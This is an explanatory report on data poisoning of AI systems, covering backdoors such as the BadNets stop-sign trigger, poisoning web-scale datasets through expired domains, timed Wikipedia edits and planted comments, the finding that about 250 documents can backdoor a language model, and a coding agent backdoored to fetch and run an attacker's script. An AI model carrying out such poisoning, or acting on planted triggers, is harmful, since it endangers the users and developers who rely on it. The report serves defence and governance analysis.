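# Data Poisoning of AI Systems: Ten Cases and the Problems They Pose for Governance

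## What data poisoning is and where it enters an AI system

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from, retrieves or stores in memory, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can do this without breaking into the running system, by placing corrupted data where the system will pick it up. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Attacks on spam filters followed.

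Definitions of data poisoning differ in scope. The American standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also includes documents planted in the sources that a chatbot searches while it answers. The broader definition fits current products better because assistants now keep taking in text long after training ends.

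### From the web page to the answer

Data collection for a modern chatbot starts with crawlers, programs that copy enormous numbers of public web pages, forum threads and encyclopaedia articles. Anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia can add material at this stage. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) then runs software that filters out duplicates and junk. Outsiders can only try to get planted material past this filter, but an employee or intruder with access to the scripts or the storage can change the filter or the data directly. Hershkovitz points out that filtering can also make poisoning harder to detect, because cleaning and normalising text can remove the irregularities that would have revealed a planted item.

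Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then uses the remaining data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that downloads a pretrained model and adapts it inherits whatever the model absorbed, so an attacker can also reach that company by uploading a poisoned model to a public repository. Such an attacker does not need to poison any data and can instead alter the parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

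Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant, using example conversations and human ratings of its answers. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text, so each entry has more influence on the model. Staff, contractors and paid annotators write the entries, as do ordinary users when the developer trains on their feedback. A malicious annotator would be hard to spot among careless ones. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, though not necessarily because of malice.

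Two more entry points open once the model is in use, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, often has more control over them than the developer. Many assistants search the web or a company's files when they answer and base their reply on the results. Anyone who can get a page into the search index, or save a file to the shared drive, can plant a document for the assistant to find (retrieval poisoning). Some assistants also store notes about their user between conversations. Both the user and the assistant can add to these notes, so the author of any page the assistant processes has a chance to insert an entry (memory poisoning).

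How hard poisoned data is to clean up depends largely on where it entered the system. A document planted for retrieval can take effect the same day, and it stops working when someone deletes it. A document absorbed in pretraining may have no effect until the model is released months later, and deleting the web page at that point does not undo its effect on the model. A document planted for retrieval can also affect the model's parameters if a developer later trains on material the system retrieved. At every stage, a defender would like to have provenance, a record of where each item came from, who changed it and how it got in. Keeping such a record is feasible for a curated set of example conversations, but very hard for text that a crawler gathered from millions of strangers.

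### Adversarial inputs and prompt injection

Poisoning is easy to confuse with attacks that leave the model unchanged for the next user, such as adversarial inputs. The attacker alters the one image or text that a trained model is about to process. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the alteration as typically too small for a person to notice.

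Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads, such as an email it is summarising. The effect normally ends with the session. But if the instructions get the chatbot to save something to its memory, the effect carries over into later conversations, and the prompt injection has caused memory poisoning.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) puts prompt injection under misuse and gives poisoning and adversarial inputs separate headings. The categories still overlap, since "model backdooring" is listed under poisoning and a "user-side" backdoor attack under misuse.

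### What the attacker is after

Some attackers want to do general damage, making a model so unreliable that its owner stops using it. In one early attack on spam filters, the attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking real messages. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on data poisoning, describes a later variant called "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower instead of less accurate.

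In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on only one or a few inputs, such as passing one malware file as harmless, and to work as usual on everything else. Researchers have extended the idea to whole groups, so that a model errs on one demographic and performs normally on the rest.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a string, an image patch or a situation. The attacker can then choose when the model fails, using any input that can carry the trigger.

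### Seven messages against a spam filter

A filter simple enough to work out on paper shows how little a targeted attack can need. Suppose it learns from 1,000 messages, 500 of them spam and 500 legitimate, and judges each word by comparing how often it turns up in the two piles:

$$\text{spam score} = \frac{\text{share of spam containing the word}}{\text{share of spam containing the word} + \text{share of legitimate mail containing it}}$$

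A score above 0.5 counts towards "spam". The word "refund" appears in 8 spam messages (1.6%) and 2 legitimate ones (0.4%), so its score is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.80.

A spammer who wants "refund" to pass the filter opens some accounts, sends them short messages containing the word, and marks each one "not spam". The filter adds them to its legitimate messages. After six such messages, 8 of 506 legitimate messages contain the word, or 1.58%, and its score has dropped to 0.503. The seventh makes it 9 of 507, or 1.78%, and the score falls to 0.47, so the filter now treats "refund" as a sign that a message is legitimate.

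The scores of other words have barely changed. For example, "meeting" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, and its score rises from 0.091 to 0.092 only because the set of legitimate messages is slightly larger. Someone who tested the filter on a new batch of ordinary mail would probably see no difference.

The seven messages are 0.7% of the training data. But suppose the filter had learned from a million messages, half of them spam, and "refund" still appeared in just 8 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones. Seven messages would still reverse what the filter learned about the word, though they would be only 0.0007% of the data. If "refund" were a common word, appearing in 80 of the original 500 spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, the spammer would need 72. The number needed depends on the clean evidence about that one word, and hardly at all on the size of the whole collection.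 A neural network is not a table of word counts, but the arithmetic gives some intuition for a result that Hershkovitz cites, in which 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor a language model with 13 billion parameters.

### The attacker's problem in general

For the spam filter, training is just counting, and the spammer can predict exactly what each extra message will do. The general version of the problem has the same two levels. Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the poison, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss (the measure of error that training drives down) and $A$ for the attacker's own objective:

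$$\max_{P} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P,\ \theta)$$

In the inner problem, on the right, the developer trains the model as usual, finding the parameters that best fit the clean data plus the poison. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker picks the $P$ that makes those trained parameters score highest on $A$. For general damage, $A$ is the model's error on clean examples. For a targeted attack, $A$ measures how firmly the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on the chosen input, and for a backdoor, how firmly it gives that answer on inputs that carry the trigger. The attacker can add only a limited number of examples to $P$, and a poisoned image still has to be a valid image.

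Attackers rarely solve this exactly, because $\theta^{*}(P)$ has no formula outside very simple cases. To compare two batches of poison, the attacker has to train a model on each, and repeat this for every small improvement. That is practical for a small classifier but not for a model that takes weeks to train. The attacker usually lacks $D$ too, so attackers commonly train a stand-in model on similar data, design the poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real target.

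An attacker can also skip the optimisation. The crudest method is label flipping, which means adding ordinary examples with the wrong labels to the training data. The spammer did this. It works well against a single target, but NIST notes that degrading a whole model may require poisoning a large share of the training data.

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) tested a shortcut that replaces the exact two-level methods, using simple linear classifiers. The shortcut blends several examples of one class into a new point where that class is densest, then gives the point another class's label. It requires no retraining and no access to the victim's data. On pairs of handwritten digits, it did about as much damage as the two-level methods, and sometimes more, even though its poison points were far from the theoretical optimum. Random label flips can do less damage because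 some land in sparse regions, where they barely affect the classifier. The experiments used only a few hundred training images at a time, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

### The stop sign

Backdoors take even less effort. The attacker chooses a trigger, pastes it onto some training examples and relabels them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard demonstration. In its scenario, a customer who lacks computing power sends a network design and training data to an outside firm. The firm sends back a trained network, and the customer accepts it if it does well enough on test images withheld from the firm.

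The training data here was a set of 8,612 photographs of American roads, with the traffic signs sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The malicious trainer copied some of the pictures, added an image about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each stop sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained as usual. The trainer built three networks, each with a different trigger. In percentages:

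| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

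The first column of figures is accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker wants to keep unchanged. The last column is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. The third standard measure is the poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied. *BadNets* reports a poison rate only for a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set.

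An attack's success rate has to be compared with how often a network trained on clean data makes errors on the same inputs. In a second version of the road-sign test, the attacker wanted any sign with a yellow square to get a random wrong label. The poisoned network's accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. But the square also lowered the accuracy of the network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker covers part of the sign, so some of the errors would have happened without the poisoning.

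Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images have no stickers on them. A network can misread nine out of ten stop signs with stickers without losing any accuracy on a test that contains none. General damage is much easier to catch because it shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch. One old defence removes any training example that makes the model less accurate, but it is weak against backdoors because the poison barely affects accuracy on clean inputs.

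The backdoor in *BadNets* was not perfectly hidden, however. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, though its average accuracy fell much less. A customer who compared it with a network without the backdoor, class by class, might have become suspicious, but still would not have known what the trigger was.

Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly higher than that of a network built from an original without a backdoor, but it fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The backdoor survived because some neurons in the American network fired only when the trigger was present, and they still did so in the Swedish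 one.

This attacker had a lot of power, including control of the training settings. Someone who plants text on the web has none of that power and can only hope that the developer's own training procedure produces the intended behavior.

### When every label is correct

A person who looked through the poisoned road-sign images would have noticed at once that stop signs with stickers on them were labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the examples slightly but leaves every label correct, so there are no wrong labels to notice.

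Such an attack suits cases where the attacker can supply data but doesn't control how it is labelled. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database and antivirus tools then label it.

One poisoning method is called feature collision. A neural network converts each image into a list of internal features and uses them to classify it. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a dog as "cat". They alter a picture of a cat, too subtly for a person to see, until its internal features nearly match those of the dog photograph. An annotator correctly labels the altered picture "cat". After training on this example, the network assigns the label "cat" to images with similar features, including the dog photograph, which nobody has altered.

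Backdoors can also be clean-label. NIST notes that these typically need more poisoned examples than mislabelled backdoors, but the attacker needs less access. Checking labels by hand would have exposed the stop signs, but it doesn't reveal a clean-label backdoor because the labels are correct.

### Who would do this

Hershkovitz sets out a long list of possible attackers. States and their contractors might want to mislead a rival's intelligence or military systems. Criminals would like a fraud detector that overlooks their transactions, and a company might want a competitor's product to get worse. Insiders have the easiest access and may act from a grievance or for pay. Protesters include artists who doctor their own pictures to spoil them for developers who take them without permission. Marketers belong on the list as well, since a firm that publishes misleading pages to get AI assistants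 to recommend its product is poisoning what they retrieve. (Publishing content for that purpose goes by the name of generative engine optimization, and much of it may be perfectly honest.)

The evidence for several of these groups is more a plausible motive than a known case. For instance, the memorandum's statement that criminals now sell "data poisoning-as-a-service" relies on blog posts.

The best-known incident may not have been data poisoning. In March 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from conversation, with racist and inflammatory messages until it produced its own. Cinà and colleagues count this as poisoning. Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but it never described the vulnerability, so it is open to dispute whether the users changed what Tay had learned or only found a way to make it repeat their messages.

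Judging by counts of reported incidents, poisoning is rare, or at least rarely noticed. Huwyler sorted 133 cases recorded in a public database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain failures for 7, leaving at most nine for poisoning and all other categories combined. Yet Cinà and colleagues report in their survey that companies named poisoning as their largest concern about deploying machine learning. Both findings can be right, because a successful poisoning attack leaves the victim's test scores unchanged, so few examples will appear in a database of public incidents.

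## Poisoning a language model through the public web

Anyone can publish text on the web, but that text can poison a language model only if it is on a page when a crawler copies it, gets past the developer's filters, and is plentiful enough to affect what the model learns. For years, most research on poisoning set aside the first two conditions and assumed that the attacker could put examples into the training set.

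### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways an outsider could be sure of getting material into a training dataset. Their first attack works on image collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures. Storage costs and copyright make it impractical to distribute that many pictures, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures can change after the list is published. When a website's owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address.

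At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. New collections were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

The researchers bought a few such domains from each of ten collections, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests they received. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test what an attacker could have done, they trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. They took ten unrelated pictures, chose a wrong label for each, such as "apple", and used each picture to replace 1,000 others whose captions contained that label. The trained model gave the wrong label to six of the ten. In a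 second test, the same method made a safety filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as obscene. The researchers also searched two collections for signs that someone had already tried such an attack, and found none.

The standard fix is for the maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and for the download software to discard any picture that no longer matches. By 2024, six of the collections included hashes, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. Three collections released after the warning had no hashes.

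Checking that downloaded pictures match the originals rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a user who insisted on a match would lose most of the pictures still available. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

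### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Language models are mostly trained on stored copies of web pages, so buying a domain after its pages have been copied has no effect. The second attack adds text to a page just before someone copies it.

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a full snapshot of the English edition twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. But a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it, even if an editor removes it a minute later. The attacker only needs to know when the software will reach a given article, and that is easy to predict, since it works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Write $t_0$ for the start of the coming snapshot, $t'_0$ for the start of the previous one, and $t'_i$ for the time at which the software copied article $i$ in the previous one. The next copy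 of that article will come at about

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t'_i - t'_0)$$

These predictions were mostly accurate to within half an hour. An attacker has to make the edit before the article is copied, but an edit made too early may be removed first. Using 18 months of edit histories, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits timed to balance these risks would end up in the snapshot. Most other language editions they examined were easier targets, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, partly because smaller encyclopaedias take less time to copy and their timing is more predictable.

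They made no edits themselves. The estimate ignores the rate limits and bans that would hinder anyone trying to vandalise thousands of articles, but it also assumes that the attacker tries each article only once.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. This would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

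### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of copied web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach that much larger portion by using software to post comments under articles and blog posts. Their analysis, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

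$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 batch of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with planted ones, which were short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Finally, they ran the software that developers use to extract a page's plain text without its menus and boilerplate, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

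The third number reflects the combined effect of several filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline. Rules on length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, which leaves 5.5% of the original pages.

The filters at this third stage removed most of the planted comments, but not because of the poison. They evaluate whole pages, and pages with their original comments didn't pass much more often (7.2%). The researchers also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived. This didn't significantly improve the survival rate, which would make sense if survival depends mainly on the rest of the page. Attackers can always post more comments, even though they can do little to improve the chances of each one.

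Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of the corpus. To reach that percentage, however, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that accepts comments.

The 3.4% is also probably too high. It counts all pages with a comment system, but in the paper's breakdown, only about 23% of these accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%. Saved pages also don't show whether a site runs a spam filter. To avoid doing harm, the researchers posted nothing on real websites and instead tested their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. These copies accepted automated comments when set to allow anonymous posting. A neglected blog may well do the same, but a busy newspaper's site presumably wouldn't.

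### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison a language model, even though anyone can pay an ad network to put text on thousands of sites without the site owners seeing it beforehand. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, when automated ad slots are still empty. Among more than a million ad slots in the archive, they found no text advertisements.

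Some crawlers do run the scripts and wait for the ads to load, so the researchers tried that on 10,000 pages. About three quarters of the slots then filled with a frame from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, mostly Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, and none of it came from advertisers. These barriers protect language models, although the ad networks built them for other reasons.

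Some developers now also use a language model to paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison through a paraphraser. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition of a prompt survived in 1.0%. When the poison was a trigger phrase followed by a harmful answer, the answer usually survived, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. A plain claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it keeps false opinions even though it removes odd strings.

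### From percentages to a fixed number

Researchers used to express the amount of planted text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the training text. They tried four attacks, then gave each model ordinary post-training on clean data.

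Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, and another made it repeat its private instructions. The third needed no trigger and biased the model towards one product or one false fact in a comparison. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared, had no measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish attack was the strongest and still worked when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

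Even a small percentage of a training set is a lot of text. In a corpus of a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 0.1% is a billion tokens. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, poisoning would get harder as training sets grew, and the largest models would be the safest.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, for eight combinations in all. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned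 documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each test three times, producing 72 models.

A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes normally until it meets the trigger and produces nonsense after it. To measure nonsense, the researchers used perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

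$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a string of even choices among ten tokens. The researchers took 300 ordinary prompts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the results. A rise of more than 50 goes with visibly degraded text.

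Inserting 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly weaken the attack.

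Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The spam filter suggests another possible explanation. The spammer's messages only had to outweigh the clean evidence about one word, and a made-up trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so the poison has nothing to outweigh. If this explanation is right, the fixed number shouldn't carry over to every kind of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found, for example, that damage to a model's general quality grows with the poisoned share of the training data.

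### Other backdoors, and the effect of clean data

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor less crude than gibberish, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved points in its original run. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

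They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to switch to German, reached an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested. A curve fitted to those runs implies that going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number needed. (The researchers warn that the exact form of the curve is sensitive to how one fits it.)

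Clean data does help if it comes after the poison. When the researchers kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, a long enough run of clean examples after the poison brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Neither an attacker on the web nor a developer unaware of the poison can control where it appears in the training order.

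Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They put a white patch on some pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled all the patched pictures "7". Pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no patch and were labelled correctly. After training, the network classified these other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time when a patch was added to them. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

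The likely explanation is that the network in the first version could attribute the label "7" to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, since it never saw them without the patch. Once it also saw many unpatched examples of these digits with correct labels, only the patch could explain why others were labelled "7". The same thing happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an archaic bird name, and it rarely adopted a 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, it adopted the persona in 71.9% of its answers to Michael.

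These fine-tuning experiments were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. But they suggest that training a test model on a suspicious dataset by itself is not a reliable safety check, because a dataset that seems harmless alone may produce a backdoor once a developer combines it with others.

### How many comments would it take?

Dividing the 250 documents by the inclusion rate for comments gives

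$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

To plant 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random from the crawl. Only about 6,500 of those would take comments, so the commenting software would post about 6,500 times. If it were limited to forms that need no account, it would have to search about 820,000 pages to post roughly the same number of comments. Graf and colleagues consider this well within reach of automated commenting. On Wikipedia, at a success rate of 6.5%, planting 250 documents would take about 3,800 well-timed edits, though editors would surely notice thousands of pages filling with gibberish.

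The division combines two experiments that don't match well. The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The test comments were 37.5 words long, or perhaps 50 tokens, and were embedded in pages about something else. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long documents. If the total amount of planted text matters, the attacker would need over thirty times as many comments.

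The 250-document result also involves different content from the comments that got through the filters. It is for gibberish after a trigger, which a moderator deletes on sight and a paraphraser almost always destroys. The comments that got through were fluent opinions, and the known dose for those is much larger. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the lowest rate they tested was 0.001% of the training text. For their largest model, that comes to around 10,000 comments in the final corpus, and an attacker would have to post about a quarter of a million to get that many in. A large spam operation could perhaps manage this, but it is a much larger undertaking than posting 6,500. A smaller dose might also work, since Graf and colleagues didn't look for the minimum.

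### What post-training removes

Neither study shows a complete attack, from a web page to a finished assistant. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting on saved pages, then trained separate models on measured amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues state that they do not demonstrate a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. They did run a simplified version of post-training on the language-switching models, using examples in which someone asks a question in German and gets an answer in English. This almost erased the backdoor from Pythia and weakened it considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test favoured the defender, because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, which a real developer would have to guess.

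Graf and colleagues used ordinary post-training data with nothing aimed at the poison. They measured how often a model preferred the attacker's company, and how far that was above the figure for a clean model of the same size. With poison at 0.1% of the training text:

| Model size (parameters) | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after post-training (percentage points) | Share of shift remaining |
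|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Models of every size learned the preference about equally well during pretraining, but post-training removed more of it from the larger ones. After post-training, the largest model chose the attacker's company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The poison in this test was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text read more like a real comment, the effect disappeared in the largest model.

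Other results suggest that this trend may not continue up to the size of commercial models. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a software agent run an attacker's commands. The backdoor survived post-training and grew stronger in larger models. Perhaps the results differ because of what the attacker plants. Ordinary post-training data contains plenty of balanced comparisons, which could weaken a bias between two companies, but it never includes a secret trigger. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, data and measurements.

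All of these models are small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about the 250-document study and adds that producing gibberish is very different from a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Still, the 250-document study contradicts the popular and reassuring idea that enough clean text makes the poisoned text harmless.

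### Who could stop it

A different party controls each factor in the HalfLife calculation for planted comments. Site owners decide who may comment. Crawl operators such as Common Crawl decide which pages to copy and in what form. Developers choose the extraction software and the filters. The attacker controls none of these stages, so Graf and colleagues treat the attack as a matter of probability. No defender controls more than one or two of the stages, and no one can trace a comment from the site where it was posted to a model trained on it.

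The site owner is in the best position to notice a burst of similar comments on one site, because it shows up in the site's logs. But an attacker could spread 6,500 comments across 6,500 different blogs, leaving almost no sign of the attack on any one of them. Requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post would help, but the owner would lose some readers' comments, and the benefit would go mainly to AI companies that the owner has no dealings with. WordPress could do more than any individual owner, since a stricter default setting would reach most of the pages that have comments.

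A crawl operator sees many sites at once and could compare successive copies of a page to flag new comments, but it has no way to tell which changes are malicious. Wikipedia has trusted editors who revert bad edits, and an image collection has original files to check against. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has neither, and that a web page can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons.

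The developer has the strongest interest in a clean model and sees the final corpus, but by then the extraction software has usually merged the article and its comments into one block of text, which the filters judge as a whole. Developers could fix this on their own by removing comments before they extract the text, or by filtering them separately, though they would lose some useful discussion along with the spam. Attackers could still publish entire websites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network has done.

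A defence that depends on several parties can fail if one of them doesn't do its part. Two of the older image collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, have published hashes for years, but neither came with an official download tool, so users relied on scripts written by volunteers. When Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each collection, only one per collection checked the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run the check as a separate step. The maintainers had done what a regulator might have asked, but most users were no safer. A rule requiring dataset publishers to provide hashes would also need to require whoever downloads the data to check them.

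Disclosure rules involve a different trade-off. When developers publish their data sources and filtering tools, outsiders can check them, but attackers can also test planted comments against the real filters. The HalfLife estimate was possible only because Dolma 3 is open. So far there is little evidence that such testing helps attackers. Repeated rewriting did not get more comments through, but the researchers tried only one method of rewriting and did not try selecting pages that the filters favour. They also expect developers of models for less widely used languages to be more exposed, because there is less text online in those languages and the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of it.

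## A command-line agent backdoored by planted web text

A command-line agent is a language model connected to a computer's terminal. The user asks for something in ordinary words, the model writes a command, and software runs it, sometimes before anyone has looked at it. Unlike gibberish or a biased opinion, a malicious command can therefore do harm without anyone reading it. Hu and colleagues tested whether text planted in a pretraining corpus could make such an agent run a command chosen by an attacker.

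The command in the study downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model learns only a fixed address, but the attacker can change the script at that address even long after training has ended. The attacker could therefore use the same backdoor to copy files one month and delete them the next.

The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. They don't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, or the format in which the finished agent will receive its requests. The developer is honest and does all the post-training on clean data. Hu and colleagues put the poison into the corpus themselves, so the study doesn't test whether it would get past crawlers and filters.

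### Two triggers and two kinds of poison

One trigger was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text. To set off the backdoor, the attacker has to get the agent to read the string, for instance by placing it on a web page.

The other trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. The researchers used Anthropic, where several of them work, and invented all the paths. A company's own machines are likely to contain many such paths, so the victims supply the trigger themselves and the attacker doesn't need access to the machines.

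The researchers also wrote the poison in two forms. The first imitated dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. Since an attacker wouldn't know the agent's chat format, the dialogues used 32 public formats that didn't include it. The second form was plain prose, such as a forum answer or a change log, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote these prose documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, so they had little in common except the trigger and the command.

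### From corpus to agent

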